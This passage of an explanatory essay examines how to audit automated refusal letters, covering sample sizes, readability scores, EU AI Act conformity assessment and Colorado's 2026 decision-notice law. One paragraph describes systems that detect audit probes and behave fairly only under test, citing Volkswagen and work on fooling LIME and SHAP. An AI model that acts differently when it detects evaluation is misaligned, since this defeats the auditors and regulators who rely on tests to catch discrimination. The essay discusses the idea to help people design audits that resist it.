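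With 50 readers in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about −7 to 31 points. That range includes a small advantage for the later learners, no difference, and a gap more than twice as large as the one observed, so the audit can't establish whether the groups differ. A bank could still truthfully report that it had found "no significant difference", and a smaller audit makes that result more likely.

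Someone also has to decide in advance how large a gap matters. If the limit is 5 points, the audit of 400 readers shows that a gap exists but not that it exceeds the limit, because the interval starts at 3. Showing that two groups are within 5 points of each other is harder still. Even if both groups scored exactly 64%, it would take about 710 readers in each to bring the whole interval inside the limit. Under the four-fifths rule, a 1978 American rule of thumb for hiring tests, a group's pass rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the best group's rate. By that rule, 58% against 70% is acceptable, since 58/70 is 83%. An auditor who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can therefore pick one that gives the verdict she wants.

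Comparisons also need a baseline from within a single group. If the auditor splits the native speakers at random into two halves of 100, the halves will typically differ by about 5 points by chance. The baseline matters even more when software scores the texts, and Veldanda's study of paired names lacked one. Suppose letters to a man and a woman with identical files differ by 30 words on average. If letters to two men with identical files differ by 28 words, sex explains very little of the difference.

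A further baseline accounts for guessing. Debt is a common reason for refusing a loan, so some readers would name it without seeing a letter. If 45% of each group name debt after hearing only that the bank refused, the letters added 25 percentage points for the native speakers and 13 for the later learners.

The interval formula assumes that readers' answers are independent. That assumption fails if the 200 readers in a group share ten letters, since a badly written letter affects all twenty of its readers. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readers per letter and ρ measures how alike their answers are. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 200 readers then provide about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval widens to about −4 to 28. Using more letters, with fewer readers for each, avoids most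 of the problem with little extra effort.

After establishing that a gap exists, the auditor can look for its cause by giving later learners the letters that the bank wrote to native speakers. If they score close to 70% on these letters, the bank has been writing worse letters to later learners. If they still score about 58%, the two sets of letters are equally good as texts but too difficult for these readers, and the bank needs a plainer version or a telephone line.

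### What automatic scores miss

Reader panels cost money, so automatic scores are tempting. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, a common measure of readability, estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Consider three sentences that Marta's bank might send:

- "We refused the loan because your balance was too high."
- "We refused the loan because your income was too low."
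- "We refused the loan because your profile was too weak."

Each of the three sentences has ten words and 13 syllables, so each scores 3.65, a little below fourth grade. The sentence about her balance is true, the one about her income is false, and the one about her profile could be sent to anyone. The formula scores all three correctly, but it doesn't measure whether they are true.

Veldanda left factual correctness out of the eight metrics because checking it would have required experts or a record of the right answers.

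Vague text can score perfectly on measures of equality. If a bank sends every refused customer the same sentence about a weak profile, the letters to men and women are identical, and every measure of the difference between them is zero. An auditor should therefore check that the letters have some content before she compares them. One easy way is to give each reader one letter and five customers' files, and ask which customer the letter is about. If readers pick the right file only about one time in five, as they would by guessing, the letters are too general to explain anything.

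A score that a regulator publishes also becomes a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A bank can raise a count of distinct reasons by telling its language model to list seven, or shorten its sentences by cutting out the figures. Some measures resist this better because the easiest way to improve the score is to improve the letter. If the score depends on whether readers find planted errors, for example, the bank can raise it by printing the data it used, which customers also need. The bank could still cheat by printing only the items that auditors usually alter, so auditors should vary the items they alter and keep their choices secret.

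Companies may also behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during it. Explanation methods can be deceived in a similar way. LIME and SHAP feed artificial cases into a system, and some of these look quite unlike real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built systems that discriminated when a case looked realistic and used a harmless input when it looked artificial. The resulting explanations often concealed the discrimination. An auditor is safer if she builds her tests from real files and reads letters that the bank has already sent, rather than letters produced for the audit.

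### Why providers mostly assess their own systems

Conformity assessment takes place before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, outside assessment is the exception for the eight areas in Annex III. A provider of a biometric system must involve a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. In the other seven areas, which include education, employment and credit, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

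Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists three checks by the provider. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include transparency towards deployers. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. In all three checks the provider is mainly comparing documents, although these must contain the results of earlier tests.

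In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators reasoned that providers should normally carry out the assessment themselves, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while systems such as credit scoring pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the other seven areas. Before it does, it has to consider how well self-assessment has protected people and whether there are enough competent notified bodies.

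Self-assessment has some value because the provider has to put its claims in writing, and an authority can use them against the provider if it later finds them false. But whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" is a matter of judgement, and the provider making that judgement also wants to sell the product.

A notified body would not have read Marta's letter either, because the assessment takes place before the sale and does not cover Article 86. The bank, which writes the letters, takes no part in the assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification of the system, so a bank would probably not trigger one by connecting its own language model to the scores and sending different letters.

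There is a partial exception if the software company sells a letter-writing module as part of the scoring system. The assessment then covers the module, and the company could test sample letters before the sale, but the bank could still edit the template afterwards.

### Where black-box scores are useful

The eight metrics are mostly not directly applicable to conformity assessments of credit or hiring systems, although Veldanda describes them as "directly applicable in third-party audits and conformity assessments". The assessment procedure does not cover a deployer's letters, and no rule sets how large a difference in length or tone is too large. The metrics are attractive mainly because they work without access to the inside of a model, but a provider that assesses its own scoring system already has that access. At most, a provider that also sells the letter-writing module could use them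 as one of several tests. Sovrano and colleagues' table of the properties that each article requires of an explanation fits a provider's task better. They suggest that lawyers and engineers use it as a checklist before choosing a method.

For third-party audits, Veldanda's claim is about half right. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's internal calculations, but she needs to run the bank's letter-writing software twice on files that differ only in a name. A consumer organisation can't make this comparison with letters collected from real customers, because their finances differ too. An auditor who can run the software can use the scores to decide, with little effort, which letters deserve a closer reading.

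To check the letters against the SHAP figures, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, an auditor also needs the applicants' profiles, the figures and the prompts. The researchers recommend auditing the letters separately from the prediction model, and have published their code and prompts, which an auditor could build on.

### Who can examine a bank's letters

Several authorities are allowed to examine the letters that banks send, but none is required to. Under the AI Act, the main ones are market surveillance authorities, which check products already in use. For banks, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

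The provider of a high-risk system must give the supervisor full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, if appropriate through a remote connection. The supervisor can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess the system against Section 2 and if other tests have failed to settle the matter. The first condition would rule out a request for source code merely to check an Article 86 explanation.

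To investigate the bank, the supervisor has to rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which the AI Act extends to deployers. The regulation allows authorities to demand documents, make unannounced inspections and obtain product samples under a cover identity. A supervisor might apply for a loan under an invented name and check what letter the bank sends, although the bank could argue that a letter is not a product sample.

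Anyone who believes a company has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* describes individuals' complaints as essential to enforcement. But complaints are a weak way to police explanations, because recipients often cannot tell when an explanation is empty or false.

The penalties are also uneven. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that breach duties on a fixed list. The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but omits Article 86. The Act therefore sets no maximum fine for giving a customer an empty or misleading Article 86 explanation. Member states must lay down penalties for every infringement, so the penalty depends on national law. By contrast, a company that gives an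 authority misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under the Act.

The Commission's AI Office has broader powers over fewer companies. Under the final text of the omnibus, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), it supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group developed both, as well as deployers within that group. It can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain it, and appoint independent outside auditors. It can also fine these companies for infringing any applicable provision, including Article 86 and others missing from the fixed list. An AI company that ranked its own job applicants with its own hiring tool might face such a fine, but Marta's bank would not, because it bought its system from someone else.

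The original Act let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, request documentation themselves. Since the omnibus, they have had to go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical testing of the system, under a paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 77* that the omnibus did not change. This is probably the Act's best opportunity to apply the truth test, because an authority that can run the system can also compare its behaviour with the letters.

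For Marta, the data protection authority is a more promising examiner than any of these. Under the GDPR it can audit a company, demand whatever information it needs, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for violating people's rights. These powers don't depend on the AI Act's timetable. The authorities in Berlin and Hamburg have already fined companies over inadequate explanations of refused credit cards. But the GDPR's right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions.

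### European standards on transparency

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Such standards could give assessors a way to check whether a system is "sufficiently transparent". The first one, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, so a company could follow it fully and still sell a system whose scores nobody can explain. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the publication of the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October.

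The plans for transparency are harder to follow. The European standards bodies intended to cover it, along with logging and human oversight, in Part 1 of prEN 18229, a standard on trustworthiness, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS. But when they sent out the draft for comment in May 2026, the title of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) mentioned only logging. A project for a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight had appeared in March (ISS, 2026), but the version in the German catalogue, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a draft dated September, concerns only human oversight. Judging by their titles, neither draft now covers transparency, though the standards bodies may be giving it a part of its own.

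A provider of a credit-scoring system will still assess itself if no transparency standard is ready by December 2027, because the lack of a standard forces providers to use a notified body only for biometric systems. Even a finished standard might do little for people like Marta, because the drafts address organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, not banks that write letters about the results.

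The drafting committees' choices will affect what counts as transparent in practice, and outsiders have an interest in seeing how the committees make them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

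### Auditors' access and independence

Research on AI audits suggests that sending queries to a system and reading the answers is often not enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need access to the inside of a model and "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and the results of the developer's own tests. The paper is about AI systems in general, but its argument also applies to refusal letters. For example, if a prompt tells a language model to leave out a customer's age, an auditor can find that instruction only in the bank's records.

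Le Merrer and Trédan showed in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020) that a customer who sees only one refusal cannot prove that the explanation is false. They compare a company that runs a hidden system to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away for a forbidden reason and blames the guest's shoes. The company can always invent a rule that gives the same refusal without the forbidden input. Someone who sees many explanations has a better chance of catching this, because the invented rules may contradict each other. If the bank tells Marta that it refuses everyone who owes more than €5,000 on cards, one approved customer who owes €7,000 shows that this isn't the rule. Finding such a contradiction may take a great many requests, so an auditor would do better with access to the system.

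Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, a study of New York City's law on hiring tools. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and the companies that supply the tools, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own environmental auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit,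 and the plants responded by polluting less.

EU law partly secures auditors' independence for one explanation duty. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, including of the statements of reasons they owe users. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. But the platform still selects and pays the auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

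Repeating an auditor's measurements helps only if two honest auditors would get the same answer. They would for pollution readings, and for a count of letters that contradict the scoring system. But if each auditor decides independently whether a letter is "meaningful", they could disagree without either being lenient, so they need to agree on the test, the readers and the threshold before they start.

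## Which rules would make an empty explanation harder to give?

An organisation that knows exactly why its system refused someone may still prefer to send an empty explanation. Organisations usually keep their motives for this private, but some became public when Colorado's attorney general drafted rules for a new explanation duty. In September and October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wrote to him objecting to parts of the draft. A lobby group has an interest in exaggerating, so its letters are better evidence of what companies want to avoid than of what compliance would cost them.

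### Why organisations stop at the form

Giving each person individual reasons costs more than sending a template. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected on the Chamber's behalf that even sending each notice by two routes would burden an employer that has thousands of applicants, and that human reviews done without software could be extremely costly and slow. The total cost is unknown, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that the state had published no analysis of what its rules would cost. Writing the letter is probably the cheap part, since software can turn attribution figures into prose, but checking the reasons and dealing with people who write back takes staff.

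Companies also worry that people will use their candour against them in court. The first draft of the rules would make them keep a written justification for every human review, and Crenshaw warned of "significant unnecessary exposure in future litigation". Lawmakers could reduce this exposure by barring courts from treating a prompt correction as an admission of fault, much as American evidence law does when someone repairs a hazard after an accident. But that would also take evidence away from the people the error harmed.

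Trade secrets and gaming both raise the concern that outsiders will work out the formula. Crenshaw argues that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. A formula that adds up twelve weighted inputs has thirteen unknown numbers, the weights and a starting value, so thirteen customers who pooled their data and exact scores could usually solve it. A model in which inputs interact would take far more customers. One customer learns almost nothing about the formula from her own score, so the risk of reverse-engineering is a decent reason to stop people collecting scores in bulk but a poor reason to hide her score from her.

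Some organisations can't explain a decision because they bought the system from someone else. Crenshaw points out that many deployers may not know where all the data in a third-party system come from. This is plausible, but a company that never asks its vendor also benefits from not knowing. Companies benefit from vague law in much the same way, because a company that is unsure what the law requires can choose the least demanding interpretation.

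Weak enforcement strengthens all these motives. Suppose giving proper reasons would cost an employer $60,000 a year, the regulator has a 5% chance of noticing empty ones, and the fine would be $500,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000, so empty letters are cheaper. In general, a fine deters only if p × F > c, where p is the chance of detection, F the fine and c the cost of complying. Here the fine would have to exceed $1.2 million, or the chance of detection 12%. Many companies comply without doing this calculation, but a rule has to deter those that do it.

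### What Colorado's new law requires

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, which aimed to prevent discrimination. Developers (roughly the AI Act's providers) and deployers had to take care to avoid it, and deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami, reports that the AI company xAI sued to stop the law in April 2026 and that the federal government moved to join the suit. On 14 May, before the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without the discrimination duties.

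The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though it largely exempts many insurers and health-care organisations. It covers any system whose output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it, so a deployer can't escape merely by having an employee sign the decision. If such a system contributes to a refusal or to materially worse terms, the deployer has 30 days to send the person:

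- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it;
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of data it used;
- an explanation of her rights to correct the data and to ask for human review.

The list does not include the reasons for the decision. Suppose a Denver landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software counted three noise complaints against her, two of which an investigation had cleared her of. The landlord writes, "We will not renew your lease. Software assessed your tenancy record, and a manager considered the result." With the standard instructions attached, this letter would satisfy the wording of the act, but the tenant could not tell from it that noise had anything to do with the refusal.

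Dana can ask for a human review, but she is entitled to one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the software's output, but the act does not give Dana that access. She can have false facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores, so the landlord would have to correct errors in its record of the complaints but not the prediction that she will be a bad tenant. The landlord may also withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so, and no authority weighs that claim as one would under *Dun & Bradstreet*. The act is stronger on equal access, because it requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English, consistent with other applicable law.

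Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami, but if he thinks the deployer can cure the violation, he must first give it 60 days to do so. An employer can therefore expect to pay no fine for a first offence if it rewrites its letters when the warning arrives. Knowing or repeated violations don't qualify for this cure period, which expires in 2030. It is unsettled how many empty letters make a "repeated" violation, and the Chamber wants only systemic or uncorrected failures to count.

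The chance of detection also looks low. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act in 2026–27, assuming the act would add two days' work a week. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered. But that duty expires with the right to cure, so only two reports are due.

### Draft rules and a suspended law

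The act requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Business groups at the hearing objected to conflicts with existing laws and to the short time left to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility (EPIC).

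The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would add requirements that the act leaves out. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically, and citing its "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it.

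Crenshaw argues that this goes beyond the act, which requires only a description. A court might agree, because the legislature listed topics that the rules might cover and reasons are not among them. But the legislature also wanted the rules to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and it is hard to describe a system's role in a refusal honestly without mentioning what counted against the person. The attorney general could still drop the requirement from the final rules.

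It is also uncertain when the attorney general can enforce any of this. In xAI's case, the court ordered him not to begin enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations of the 2024 law or its replacement. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion xAI was about to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a law firm's analysis, quotes the order and gives 11 June as the last date for the motion. Enforcement was still suspended on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Read literally, the order protects this conduct permanently, so the attorney general could never act against a landlord over an empty notice sent before the ruling. The dispute may fade because the new act drops many of the provisions xAI attacked (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature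 Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

Even without the order, enforcement would be lenient at first. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. A bland letter that omits the real reason for a decision rarely looks egregious, and its recipient can seldom prove that the omission was intentional.

### Reasons, records and readers

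The new rules have no track record yet, so the case for each drafting choice rests on what it would change for someone like Dana. Each row of this table adds a requirement to the one above it:

| Requirement | What a letter that complies might tell Dana |
|---|---|
| The act alone | "Software assessed your tenancy record, and a manager considered the result." |
| Specific principal reasons and the score | "The main reason is your history of lease violations. Your risk score was 82 out of 100." |
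| The data used | "We counted noise complaints on 3 March, 19 May and 2 June 2026." |

Only the last letter shows her the mistake. The August draft would let the landlord send the second letter instead, because it treats "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. American lenders have long been able to send the same sort of noun phrases. A better list would require the value of each factor as well as its name, such as "three complaints" or "eight months in your job".

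Precise lists and open standards fail in different ways, so a rule can combine them. The August draft does this by also requiring notices to be understandable to consumers, taking their vulnerabilities into account. However, this means honest companies can't be sure in advance that a notice is clear enough.

Testing notices on readers would reduce that uncertainty, and a company could use the same tested template for thousands of people. EU law already requires the leaflets in medicine packets to reflect consultations with the patients who will read them. Colorado's draft does not require such testing for decision notices. But the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) mentions testing whether chatbot users remain aware they are talking to software, so the drafters are familiar with the idea. A company could test only its easiest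 notices, so the regulator should choose the sample.

Showing people the data would do the most to expose factual errors, and it depends least on how well the explanation is written. Under the August draft, Dana could request every piece of data used about her and the resulting score, but the landlord would have up to 45 days to respond, and she might have moved out by then. The draft would suspend the decision "where possible" while the landlord corrects the data, but this helps only if she already suspects a mistake. Printing the main entries in the first letter would be much better for her, and easy for a landlord whose software has just processed them.

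Crenshaw would have companies disclose categories of data instead of the scores, and categories of sources instead of names. If Dana were told only "tenancy records", she would be little more able to find the error than if she were told nothing. The Chamber's fallback proposal on sources is more reasonable. A deployer would name only the company that supplied the data directly, not those further up the chain. The affected person would at least know whom to ask next, though she might have to ask several companies in turn.

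### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote observe that a person who contests a decision normally has to find the error herself, while developers and decision-makers have to show that a system is reliable overall. The August draft would shift part of her burden to the deployer. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be in breach, even if nobody could show what the real reasons were. If it got its data from someone else and had no documents to support the data, the person's word that the data were wrong would be enough. The deployer would also need specific evidence to refuse a human review as commercially unreasonable.

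Crenshaw describes the duty to be able to explain decisions as an "explainability mandate" that would in practice prohibit some systems. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) likewise concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply the reasons for an individual result. This is the rule's main attraction for anyone who wants real explanations, because an employer that risks a penalty will ask about reasons before it buys, and a vendor with no answer will lose sales. The drawback is that some accurate systems may become unusable, and whether simpler models could replace them without much loss depends on the data.

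However, although a deployer that can't explain its decision is in breach of the draft, it can refuse to explain just by stating that a trade secret is involved. Developers would have to cite their legal authority for withholding information and supply a substitute that does not reveal the secret. Applying the same rule to deployers would make it much harder for them to use secrecy as an excuse.

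The burden of proof also affects who owes a notice. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that a careful employee who reaches the same conclusion as the software gets no credit for it. That is a fair criticism of the presumption's accuracy, but the landlord, unlike Dana, has records of what its manager did. If the presumption is wrong, the landlord either sends an unnecessary notice or produces its records.

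California requires fuller explanations than Colorado, but for fewer people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, let people ask for the output and how the system processed their information to produce it. But the rules cover only larger or data-intensive businesses, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A company can avoid them by having an employee who understands the output analyse it along with other relevant information, and giving her the authority to change the decision.

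### Reviewers and private claims

An explanation is more valuable when a reviewer can reverse the decision, because the person affected can use what she has learned to challenge it. Colorado's act requires the reviewer to have that authority and forbids defaulting to the software's output. The August draft adds that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer should not have made the original decision or be a subordinate of whoever did. The reviewer would also have to give reasons that address the evidence, not just repeat the system's general logic. Crenshaw replies that small firms may have nobody independent to ask. That is true of a landlord with two employees, and is presumably why the draft includes the qualifier.

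One of the draft's examples shows how a review can become a formality. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but does not look at the underlying evidence. If the score was low because of somebody else's debt, the reviewer would not find out. The example is also hard to reconcile with the act, which requires reviewers to consider relevant, available primary evidence.

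The draft treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. Crenshaw rightly objects that a review can confirm a decision without being a sham, since most decisions may be correct. A reversal rate is a poor measure for the same reason. It would be fairer to slip some files with known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

Private lawsuits would help detect more violations without a larger public budget. The act creates no new right to sue, though it leaves claims under existing discrimination and consumer law intact. EPIC criticises this, and the criticism is hard to dismiss because the attorney general has only two days of staff time a week for enforcement. But people who sue would also tend to focus on violations that are easy to prove. If they could sue over any missing item, lawyers would look for notices without a version number, and companies would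 spend their money on completing the list. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already lets refused borrowers sue, with punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual, yet lenders can still give "length of residence" as a reason because the rules allow it. A right to sue would help most if it covered false reasons and refusals to show the data, because a court can check both against records.

### Do explanation rights ask too much of algorithms?

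Some philosophers would object to most of these rules. Huang and Grote summarise what they call institutional critiques, by Taylor and by Karlan and Kugelberg. These critics argue that a right to explanation demands far more transparency than people expect of service industries, public policy or even the best science. They say that holding algorithms to a higher standard than traditional decision-making would distort how institutions work, so the right should be thoroughly revised or should not exist.

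Colorado's act is open to this objection. If Dana's landlord stopped using its software and let the manager decide on a hunch, the act would not require it to give her notice, data or a review. A rule that makes deciding on a hunch cheaper than using software could lead to worse decisions with less explanation. Crenshaw predicts, without giving figures, that some small businesses would give up AI tools.

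Requiring more of human decision-makers would also remove the unequal treatment. Regulation B has covered both human and automated refusals for decades without making lending impossible. There are also reasons to require somewhat more of software. One faulty rule can affect every applicant in the same way, whereas a bad manager affects only the people whose files she handles. A company can also rerun a program on altered data to see which factors mattered, but it can't test a manager's memory this way.

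The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right on grounds that do not depend on algorithms. According to Huang and Grote, she bases it on informed self-advocacy, which centers on the ability to contest decisions. Dana cannot speak up for herself if she doesn't know what the landlord holds against her, even if the manager counted the complaints by hand. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano make a related argument for recourse, that people can plan their lives only if institutions are regular and understandable enough to show them how to avoid a bad outcome. Other philosophers accept the right but doubt that self-advocacy is enough to justify it.

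Grote and Paulo make a more practical objection: most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge needed to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. If so, sending Dana a chart does nothing to help her advocate for herself. This is a strong argument against technical explanations, but a weak one against showing her the dates of three complaints. Taylor also doubts that explanations identify what really made the difference. Huang and Grote, citing Baron, reply that counterfactuals can do so under certain conditions.

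Others would put the effort into making decisions accurate and fair in the first place. Experts can judge a model's reliability from its track record without explaining individual results, much as the public relies on scientists to check each other's work. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people a year. If better data cut that by a fifth, 100 more people would get loans. If good explanations led 50 of the 500 to challenge the refusal and half of them won, 25 would benefit. On these invented figures, improving accuracy helps more people, including those who would never challenge a refusal.

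But 400 people would still be wrongly refused, and a good track record does not help someone whose file contains a mistake. Lenders also rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so their accuracy figures are weakest for refusals. Successful challenges are one of the few ways to find such errors. Discrimination is different, because a duty to test for it can reveal what no single letter would. Colorado's 2024 law contained such duties, but the legislature removed them in the same act that created the new notices.
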